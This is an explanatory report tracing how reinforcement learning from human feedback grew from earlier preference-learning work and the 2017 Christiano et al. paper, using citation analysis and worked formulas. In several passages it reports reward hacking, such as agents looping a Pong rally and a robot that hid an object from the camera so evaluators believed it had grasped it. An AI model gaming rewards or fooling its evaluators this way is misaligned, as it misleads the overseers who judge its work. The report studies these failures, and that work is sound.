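# How reinforcement learning from human feedback went from a safety proposal to standard practice, as seen in citations

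## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what does a citation record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their picks, and the system then trains to behave in ways the second program predicts people will prefer. In 2017, safety researchers brought the method to deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks. In 2022, the AI company OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a set of language models that follow written instructions, and later that year ChatGPT. It has since become a standard stage in training language models.

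Papers that adopted the method cited earlier papers, and anyone can count those citations to follow roughly how a piece of safety research moves into general use. How well this works depends largely on what authors mean when they cite a paper, which is often less than a reader might suppose.

### Rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule that assigns this number is the reward function. A chess program, for example, might receive 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it usually gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and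 Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The policy is then the language model itself, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt.

Writing a reward function is often very hard outside games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which readings amount to a clean table. A designer could use a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal, such as one given whenever the camera sees no crumbs, but then the robot would get the same reward for covering the camera as for wiping the table. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly in a way the designer did not want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning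 from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

One way around the problem is to have the agent copy a person who does the task well. This helps only when a person can do the task, and nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and an unhuman shape should walk. An agent that learns from demonstrations also struggles to outdo the demonstrator. RLHF relies instead on people's judgments, which take less skill than demonstrations. A person who could never write a good sonnet can often tell which of two sonnets is better.

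### From comparisons to a trained policy

The procedure has three steps, which a summarisation project at OpenAI illustrates. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with a language model already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

The first step was to collect comparisons, in which paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better summary. Christiano and colleagues had found that people gave comparisons more easily than scores, such as marks out of ten, in some domains, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred. Comparisons also suit qualities such as tone or politeness, which have no single correct answer for a labeller to write out.

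Next comes the reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Researchers need it because reinforcement learning can use up hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could judge directly. In language work they usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

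P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If they are 2 and 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that a person prefers the first response is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

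The researchers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The training penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeller's choice. In the worked case, this is about 0.31 if the labeller chose the first response and about 1.31 if she chose the second, so an unexpected choice moves the rewards more than an expected one. A probability suits this data better than a strict ranking because people disagree. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77% of a subset of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73%.

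The third step is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model in place of a hand-written reward function. The language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the kinds of summary that score well more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The researchers can then gather new comparisons on the improved model's output and repeat the process.

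With nothing else in place, this last step tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited stock of comparisons and is a fair guide only to text that resembles them. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train the policy to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

where π is the policy in training and π_start is the model as it stood before this step. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability of a response and its old probability, and average over the responses that the new policy gives. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. The number β sets the price of moving. If training has made some response ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with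 β at 0.1 that response loses 0.23 from its reward. At β = 0 nothing holds the policy back, and at a very large β it hardly moves.

The penalty keeps the model from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. Suppose labellers slightly favoured summaries that mention a date. The reward model might learn to score the date and little else, and a policy trained without a penalty could end up writing strings of dates. The starting model would almost never write such a string, so the penalty on it is large. Stiennon and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the output varied and deter the policy from settling on one kind of answer.

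A search for either "preference-based reinforcement learning" or "RLHF" alone will miss papers. Academics had studied reinforcement learning from comparisons under the first name since 2011. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper used this older name, although later authors often cite it as a founding work of RLHF, a label that other researchers introduced some years afterwards. Some researchers treat the two names as synonyms, while others use RLHF for a wider class that includes corrections, numerical ratings and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons.

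### What a citation records

A citation is an acknowledgement in one work that another is relevant to it. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) distinguish between the entry in a paper's reference list and the mention in its text, both of which are called citations. A citation count is the number of works in a given database that list a paper among their references as of a given date. Databases cover different works, so the same paper has several counts at once.

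Eugene Garfield, the pioneer of citation indexes, listed fifteen reasons for citing in 1962, and *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2017) sorts the reasons that later researchers proposed into thirteen types. Four reasons matter most here: an author may want to credit whoever had an idea first, acknowledge a method, tool or dataset, criticise earlier work, or, very often, give background near the start of a paper on what else exists. For example, four papers might cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) in different ways: one trains a robot with its method, one argues that the method teaches systems to please their judges, one names it as the origin of RLHF, and one lists it with six others after the words "recent work on alignment". Each adds one to the citation count, so the total doesn't show why any of them cited it.

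In the field closest to reinforcement learning from human feedback, papers most often cite other work for background. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019) introduced *SciCite*, a dataset of 11,020 citations from papers in computer science and medicine. Of these, 58% are labelled as background, 29% as use of a method and 13% as comparison of results, based on the text around the citation. For *Status drives how we cite* (2020), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues instead asked 9,380 authors across 15 fields how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their own papers. The authors reported a minor or very minor influence for 54% of the references.

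Stricter tests give much lower figures for real use. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) describes two samples from computational linguistics, the source of much language-model research. In one, 14.6% of citations were important, meaning that the citing paper had used or extended the cited work; in the other, 10.3% of references were influential. The gap between 10% and the 46% that remains in the authors' survey depends mostly on how strictly use is defined. Open criticism seems rare by any standard. Tahamtan and Bornmann's 2017 review reports a study of an immunology journal in which 2.4% of citations were negative. Immunologists may criticize each other less than machine-learning researchers do, so that figure is only a hint, but it suggests that a large count seldom consists mainly of criticism.

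Papers tend to be cited differently as they age. In *The changing role of cited papers over time*, Lin, van Eck and colleagues (2025) examined the full text of about 220,000 papers citing 883 works from the year 2000, each of which had gathered at least 1,000 citations. The share of references to these works that were mentioned more than once in the text fell from 37% in citing papers from 2000 to 25% in those from 2016. Over the same years, the share of mentions in the opening third of the text, where introductions appear, rose from 36% to 56%. The citing papers also came to share fewer references with the works they cited. Lin and colleagues interpret these changes as a move from direct engagement towards citation as background or as a symbol for an idea. The exact percentages may not apply to machine learning, which publishes mainly at conferences, because the full texts all came from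 one publisher's journals. Still, one would expect the same shift in citations to a paper that gives a whole method its name.

However, the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues found that highly cited references were more likely to have had a major influence on the citing work. The chance was 6.2% for a reference with a single citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Researchers find famous papers earlier in a project and read them more closely. This is compatible with the result on ageing, because Lin and colleagues followed the same papers through time, while the survey compared papers of different fame at a single date. Citations of a celebrated paper can therefore reflect a major influence, though about four in five do not, even at 10,000 citations.

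Evaluators hope to measure what Bornmann and Leibel call knowledge flow, in which an author takes an insight from another publication into his or her own work. A citation without such a flow inflates the count. Counts also miss uses that are never published, which matters for a method that companies use. An engineer can train a commercial model with RLHF and publish nothing, and no database will record it. A citation count can therefore overstate or understate how much people used a paper.

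### Safety research, capabilities research and spillover

Safety-motivated research is work whose authors say they did it to prevent unintended or harmful AI behaviour. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems more able or more useful. Spillover is an effect of research on an aim other than the one its authors intended. It can run in either direction. A technique for making systems follow people's wishes may also make them better products, and money spent on the products may pay for better safety tools. Knowledge flow is weaker than spillover, because capabilities researchers can borrow from a safety paper, and cite it honestly, without making any system more able.

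The first two definitions overlap because people do research for more than one reason. Stiennon and colleagues set out to produce better summaries, which would ordinarily count as a capability. They also wrote that they were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about AI systems failing to do what humans want, and that these systems' mistakes will become harder to notice as they take on more important tasks. Their paper therefore belongs in both classes. But a motive is easy to state, and a paper can mention safety in its introduction without studying it in its experiments.

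One could instead define safety research by its effects. *Safetywashing* (2024) does so, limiting the term to research goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. It analyzes dozens of models and finds that scores on many safety benchmarks, the field's standard tests, rise with general ability and with the computing power used in training. This is a good reason to distrust a safety label. But under this definition, safety research could never spill over into capabilities, because any work that did would no longer count as safety research. Defining safety research by its stated motive leaves open whether spillover happens, but it requires taking authors at their word.

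*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers measure how much a safety method also raises general capabilities, for instance by checking accuracy on a standard image-recognition test, and that they aim to improve safety relative to capabilities. It also warns against pitting safety research against capabilities research, because greater capability can both improve and reduce safety.

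## Did learning from human preferences begin as a safety idea?

The stated aim of most early research on learning from people's judgements was to build robots and programs that needed fewer trials to train and that people without programming skills could teach, not to make AI safer. Safety researchers later came to similar techniques because they worried that people cannot check most of what an AI system does. The 2017 paper drew on both lines of work.

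### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for it. A machine could acquire a skill from an expert, and a scientist could work out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The main difficulty is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the expert did. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that separates the observed behaviour from worse alternatives as sharply as possible.

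*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) considers tasks such as highway driving, in which a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. In practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Abbeel and Ng considered this a significant barrier to wider use of reinforcement learning, a concern more about usefulness than danger.

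Their method assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something, and w lists how much each feature matters. A policy's expected total reward is then w · μ, where μ is the average amount of each feature the policy accumulates, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is very small.

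This works because a policy that matches the expert's features must also come close to the expert's score. Suppose the expert spends 90% of the time in the middle lane and 5% too close to another car, while the learner manages 88% and 6%. If the true weights are 0.3 and −0.7, the expert scores 0.235 and the learner 0.222. Under the limits Abbeel and Ng set on the weights, the gap can't exceed about 0.022. The learner can therefore drive nearly as well as the expert without anyone discovering the expert's true reward function, but the method still needs an expert who can drive.

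### Learning from approval

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", requires less of the teacher. Knox and Stone wanted people to be able to pass on what they know quickly and easily, ideally without understanding how the program learns. The trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button.

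The fuller account, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), describes a simple loop. At each step, the program checks whether the trainer has sent a signal. If so, it compares the signal with the approval its model predicted for the agent's last action, and adjusts the model. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8, and the model's prediction for similar actions goes up. If the trainer does nothing, the program leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or already be satisfied. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

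TAMER's model of approval has much the same role as the reward model in RLHF. But a TAMER agent pursues only immediate approval, because an attentive trainer is assumed to have already considered each action's long-term effects, while the agent in the 2017 paper maximised the total predicted reward over time. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so that the same action would earn less approval later. Comparisons partly avoid this problem, since a stricter trainer can still say which of two attempts is better.

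Knox and Stone had also argued by 2009, eight years before Christiano and colleagues, that judging a task takes less skill than demonstrating it. One of their examples was flying a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert.

The motives in the 2009 paper were mostly practical. Knox and Stone wanted to reduce the number of trials, do without a hand-written reward function and let ordinary people teach. In their experiments on two tasks, agents with human trainers reached a good policy faster than agents that learned alone. They also wrote that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. They presented this danger as one of the drawbacks of learning by trial and error, and their experiments measured how fast the agent learned, so it is a safety motive only on a generous reading.

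Even TAMER had predecessors. Knox and Stone describe one called Cobot, a program that Isbell and colleagues had placed in the online community LambdaMOO. It used people's reactions directly as its reward. Kaufmann and colleagues date that work to 2001. Knox and Stone claimed a new contribution in modeling the trainer's intentional feedback, which lets the agent keep acting after the trainer has left.

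### Learning from comparisons

The use of comparisons comes from preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour's group and Cheng's group introduced it independently in 2011. A person might compare two whole sequences of behaviour, or two actions available to the agent in the same situation.

By 2017 the field was large enough for Wirth and colleagues to publish a survey of it. Later writers disagree about what the field had covered. Wirth and colleagues counted reward learning as part of it, and so did Christiano and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues (2020) describe preference-based reinforcement learning more narrowly, as adjusting the policy directly from people's preferences without a reward model. That would make the reward model look like an addition by the safety researchers. The broader description seems better, because Christiano and colleagues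 used it for their own work.

### How safety researchers came to the problem

In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell recast inverse reinforcement learning as a safety problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Abbeel and Russell had each co-written one of the early papers described above. The 2016 paper began with Norbert Wiener's warning from 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. The group called the task of giving a machine the right purpose the value alignment problem, and wrote that a solution would have long-term implications for humanity and short-term use in products such as self-driving cars.

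Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that plain inverse reinforcement learning does not solve this problem. A robot that adopts the human's reward function would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should help the human get coffee. It also learns less than it could from watching an expert, because someone who does a task efficiently is often a poor teacher. They therefore described a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

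One of their examples shows that a person can get a better result by acting to inform a robot than by acting as she would alone. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for a paperclip, it can now infer only that a paperclip is worth more than 0.5, so its average guess is 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If she had made one of each, and the robot had taken this as a sign that she values the two almost equally, she would have given up 0.02 and gained 4.1.

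The proposal closest to RLHF appeared in the same month. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The six authors, including Paul Christiano, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought talk of superintelligent machines often led to needless speculation, so they chose problems that researchers could already run experiments on. Their example was an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to save time, cover up a mess instead of cleaning it, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry office habits onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

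The remaining problem, which they called scalable oversight, is the one that involves human feedback. The robot's real objective might be how pleased its user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker, less accurate signals, such as whether any dirt is visible.

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of occasions but researchers judge it on all of them. One approach was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. The agent could also ask for the reward when the answer would teach it most. They hoped such training would encourage openness, because a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's pleased reaction a worse guide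 to the careful evaluation on which the robot is judged.

They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts. Next would come Atari games, then harder tasks, possibly robot locomotion, in which a person would supply the rewards directly. The 2017 paper, which Christiano and Dario Amodei also co-wrote, followed this plan fairly closely, using Atari games and simulated robots.

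The idea came partly from less formal safety writing. Amodei and colleagues wrote that their discussion drew heavily on an informal online essay by one of them, and Kaufmann and colleagues credit Christiano with introducing semi-supervised reinforcement learning in 2016. In these early discussions, the feedback was absolute: the agent would ask how many points it had just scored, rather than ask a person to choose between two attempts. The safety writing contributed a reason to use human judgement sparingly and a plan for doing so with deep learning, while the comparisons came from the academic work.

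The 2016 paper did not present reward prediction as new either. It cited an earlier study that had used direct human feedback as the reward, and noted that many existing algorithms already contained something close to a reward predictor. It also predicted, a year before the 2017 paper, that success would help reinforcement learning in general, apart from any benefit to safety.

Their list later shaped what people count as safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it a commonly cited taxonomy and notes that it drew on a survey of 170 papers, but argues that such frameworks leave out important parts of real accidents. A list like this can also lead people to reclassify older work as safety research. For example, a study of how robots explore without damage becomes a safety paper once someone files it under safe exploration, even if its authors didn't intend it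 as one.

### Where the papers sit in a map of citations

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) is the most direct attempt to locate reward learning within AI safety, and it raises the same question of topic and motive. Toner and Acharya used a map of scientific literature built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. They searched it for work on robustness (how systems fail in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (how models work inside), and reward learning.

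They began with keywords, which for reward learning included "inverse reinforcement learning", "imitation learning", "human feedback" and "wireheading" (an agent tampering with its own reward). They kept clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword from their full list and at least half of the papers were about AI. Forty-two clusters met both conditions. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each and narrowed the set to 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped those in which less than 40% of papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, of which three, with 4,039 papers, concerned reward learning.

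The brief gives the share of relevant papers in these three clusters twice, and the figures do not agree:

| Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Relevant, main text | Relevant, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn from and work with people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 68% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% | 56% |
| Ways for people to teach robots, including feedback | 435 | 62% | 59% |

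Each estimate has a margin of error of plus or minus 10 percentage points. The small difference for the cluster of 435 papers hardly matters, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 81% and 56%, and Toner and Acharya do not explain it. The overall effect is modest, since the higher figures imply about 2,900 relevant papers (72% of the total) and the lower ones about 2,550 (63%). All three clusters pass the 40% threshold with either set of figures.

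A paper counts as "relevant" here if it concerns reward learning, whatever its authors' reasons for writing it. Toner and Acharya looked for work in which a system learns or infers its reward, especially from a person. They left out, for example, studies of how people respond to robots' faces. They kept learning from demonstrations as a borderline case, although much of that work did not seem to aim at richer reward functions and might matter little for safety.

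The most-cited works in the three clusters suggest that the field was older than its safety label. A 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration by Argall and colleagues ranked first, followed by the inverse reinforcement learning papers of 2004 and 2000. Their age alone is weak evidence, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. But older papers on robustness and interpretability had the same advantage, and the leading papers in those areas still dated from 2014 and 2015.

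The robustness clusters held almost no papers before 2014 and grew rapidly from around 2017. Reward learning also grew substantially in the second half of the 2010s, but less rapidly and from a larger base. Toner and Acharya suggested this may be because interest in robotics was steadier than interest in deep learning. They concluded that reward learning fit "AI safety" less well than the other two areas did. They knew of individual researchers who worked on it because it is hard to specify what a system should do, but much of the work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

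*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was in a different cluster, a mixed group of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI that included Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By this measure, the self-described AI safety literature was still largely separate from the literature on learning rewards from people.

The method probably exaggerates the separation somewhat. Toner and Acharya warn that reward learning with deep networks might fall into a cluster about deep reinforcement learning in general, which they would not have counted. That cluster is a likely place for the 2017 paper and its successors. None of the search keywords included "preference", so the search could also have missed a cluster of preference-based work. The brief is good evidence about the robotics tradition but much weaker evidence about the deep-learning work that led to RLHF.

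### What "safety-originated" can fairly mean

Safety researchers did not invent learning from human feedback, or even learning from human comparisons. Knox and Stone had a working model of human approval by 2009, and Akrour's and Cheng's groups were using preferences in 2011. But the people who made the method work with deep networks in 2017 belonged to safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of them had published a safety argument for this kind of research in 2016. In this report, calling RLHF a "safety proposal" refers to the 2017 version of the method and the reasons they gave for building it.

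Even the narrower claim doesn't establish how much depended on the safety teams. Academic researchers were also moving towards deep learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace TAMER forward to 2018 work by Warnell and colleagues that adapted it to deep networks. Someone outside the safety teams might well have combined comparisons with deep reinforcement learning within a few years, for the same practical reasons that had motivated the field since 2000.

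## What did the 2017 paper show, and who cited it first?

In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues made an existing idea work on much harder tasks. Their approach most resembled that of Akrour's group, which had worked on small problems and on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom. In those settings, the group could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and agents that learned Atari games from the screen. They called this increase in scale their key contribution.

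### How the training worked

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons, fitted the reward model and trained the agent at the same time, so the reward model kept changing while the agent learned from it.

A person saw two video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and could choose the left one or the right one, call a tie, or click "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the program discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour instead. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. When clips were too short, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Judging a single frame took nearly as long as judging a clip, and the reward model learned much less from it.

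The summarisation model described earlier scored a whole response, whereas this reward model predicted a reward for each step, so the Bradley-Terry formula used the total of the predicted rewards over each clip. An Atari clip had 25 steps. If the model predicts 0.10 per step for one clip and 0.06 for the other, the totals are 2.5 and 1.5, and the first clip has a 0.73 chance of being preferred. The person comparing the clips never has to identify the step that made one better. Fitting the model to many comparisons raises the predicted reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common.

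People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that an answer was random, which turns a predicted probability P into 0.9P + 0.05. Suppose the model gives a clip a 0.001 chance of winning and the person picks it anyway. The correction lowers the training penalty for that answer from about 6.9 to about 3.0, so one mistake distorts the learned rewards less.

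Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and used the average of the three as the agent's reward. To choose which pairs of clips to show people, they drew ten candidates for every pair they needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models put the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the person's answer will correct at least one of them, whereas there is probably less to learn if all three estimates are 0.8. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

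The researchers asked for more human comparisons early in training than later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips of an untrained agent, and the rate of comparisons had fallen by half by two million time steps. The researchers also removed other clues to the true goal. For example, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen, and they let a robot's attempt continue after it fell over, because ending it early would hint that falling is bad.

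### Results against the true reward

Atari games and the standard robot tasks come with their own reward functions. Christiano and colleagues hid these functions from the agents that learned from preferences between clips, then used them to measure how well the agents had done. They compared agents trained on people's preferences, on the preferences of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward (a synthetic oracle), and on the true reward itself, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

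Most of the people were contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They averaged three to five seconds per pair, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For the Atari games, their instructions were to play the game for five minutes first.

Most of the eight robot tasks involved making a simulated body move to the right or keeping a pole upright. With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight, although training was less stable. Comparisons from people were between 50% and 100% as useful as the oracle's, depending on the task. The exception was a robot called Ant, on which people did clearly better than the oracle. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was more useful than the original reward function's bonus for staying upright.

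Agents trained on 1,400 of the oracle's comparisons did slightly better than agents that received the true reward, which was surprising because the oracle based its answers on that same reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so agents got useful feedback earlier. In the proceedings version, they added that changes in the scale of the rewards, or a setting that encouraged exploration, might explain part of the difference.

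Atari was harder. On each of seven games they used 5,500 human comparisons, and the results varied a good deal:

- On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 comparisons from the oracle were enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning or come close.
- On *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, agents trained by the oracle got near that level but learned more slowly.
- On *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they improved substantially and never caught up.
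- On *Enduro*, a driving game, people did better than the standard algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for comparison. An agent that tries actions at random seldom overtakes a car, so it seldom earns anything. The labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

On most games, training on human answers worked as well as, or slightly worse than, training on the same number of answers from the oracle. It often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer oracle answers.

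These comparisons between people and the oracle are rough because each result with human feedback came from a single run, while the others were averages of three or five runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from one run to the next. One author also supplied the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks, so the evidence about non-experts comes from the other six and from the Atari games.

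A central part of Christiano and colleagues' case was that their method needed little human feedback. In the paper, they put the share of interactions that received feedback at less than 1%, but in the abstract on the conference website they put it at about 0.1%. The Atari settings fit the first figure better, since 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of a run's 50 million time steps, or 0.55%. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in wages, for five hours at the US minimum wage, so cutting the human time further would have saved little.

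Christiano and colleagues also tested training the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of the oracle's choice between two clips. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so much in size that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

### The backflip

The benchmark tasks served to check the method, since anyone who already has a reward function doesn't need to learn one. The harder test was teaching behaviours that had no reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They taught another robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons. With about 1,300 comparisons, they taught an *Enduro* agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes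 in the background confused it.

The researchers gave the feedback for these tasks themselves and judged the results by watching videos. This shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how often it does. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, adds a comparison. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the result was much less elegant than the one from human feedback. The comparison covers only one trick and one hand-written function, and the researchers were judging their own method, but it makes the method's practical appeal easy to see.

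According to the same announcement, the agent had about 70 hours of total experience in the simulator. Each of the 900 comparisons used two 1.5-second clips, so together they covered 45 minutes of that experience, or about 1%.

### Where it failed

Agents trained by people never learned to beat the first level of *Qbert*. Christiano and colleagues thought short clips of the game might be confusing and hard to judge. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system had failed to work at all in a couple of games, and named *Qbert* and *Breakout*. They presumably meant agents trained by people, since agents trained by the oracle made progress on both games.

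When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent later reached situations that no person had judged, and the reward model had to extrapolate. In *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going forever. Leike and colleagues called this reward hacking and explained that the reward model can overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, which draws the agent towards them. The remedy in 2017 was to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training.

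Fresh comparisons do not help when the evaluator has been fooled. In the announcement, but not in the paper, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators answered sincerely about what they saw, and their answers taught the wrong behaviour. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This is probably the most important failure for the safety argument, because the case for human feedback assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it.

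### What the authors said it was for

Christiano and colleagues first gave a practical reason for their work. In the abstract, they wrote that for reinforcement learning systems to be useful in the real world, "we need to communicate complex goals to these systems." In the introduction, they added that solving this problem would greatly expand the possible impact of deep reinforcement learning. They then connected it to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The word "safety" occurs in the paper only in the title of that last reference. In the final paragraph, they returned to this concern, hoping that powerful systems might serve complex human values instead of simple goals.

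The announcements emphasized safety. OpenAI began its announcement with the words "One step towards building safe AI systems", warned that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour, and ended by inviting readers to join its safety team. Leike and colleagues wrote about DeepMind's technical AI safety team and its collaboration with OpenAI, and referred readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for background.

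The same people wrote for two audiences, and both motives look genuine. The paper is safety-motivated research by this history's definition, because they said they hoped to address misalignment. They also said they wanted reinforcement learning to reach more tasks, which is a capabilities aim. A researcher who read only the conference paper could easily have taken it for a contribution to reinforcement learning with a sentence or two about values.

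The reviewers seem to have taken it that way. Christiano and colleagues presented the paper at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences. The conference published three reviews of the paper, and none mentions safety, misalignment or human values.

The first reviewer recommended acceptance, praised the experiments and the importance of the problem, and predicted "a lot of attention from the community". The reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people were judging something other than reward. For example, a labeller may prefer a clip of a car about to overtake because of what will happen next. If so, human comparisons already reflect predictions about what follows the clip, which would help to explain why training on them sometimes worked better than training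 on the true reward.

Of the other two reviewers, one called the method a trivial extension of earlier work to larger problems. The other found the paper clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and was less enthusiastic if the main advance was using a neural network and moving to Atari and simulated robots. This reviewer also objected to the result in which training on the oracle's comparisons beat training on the true reward, and found the explanation unsatisfying.

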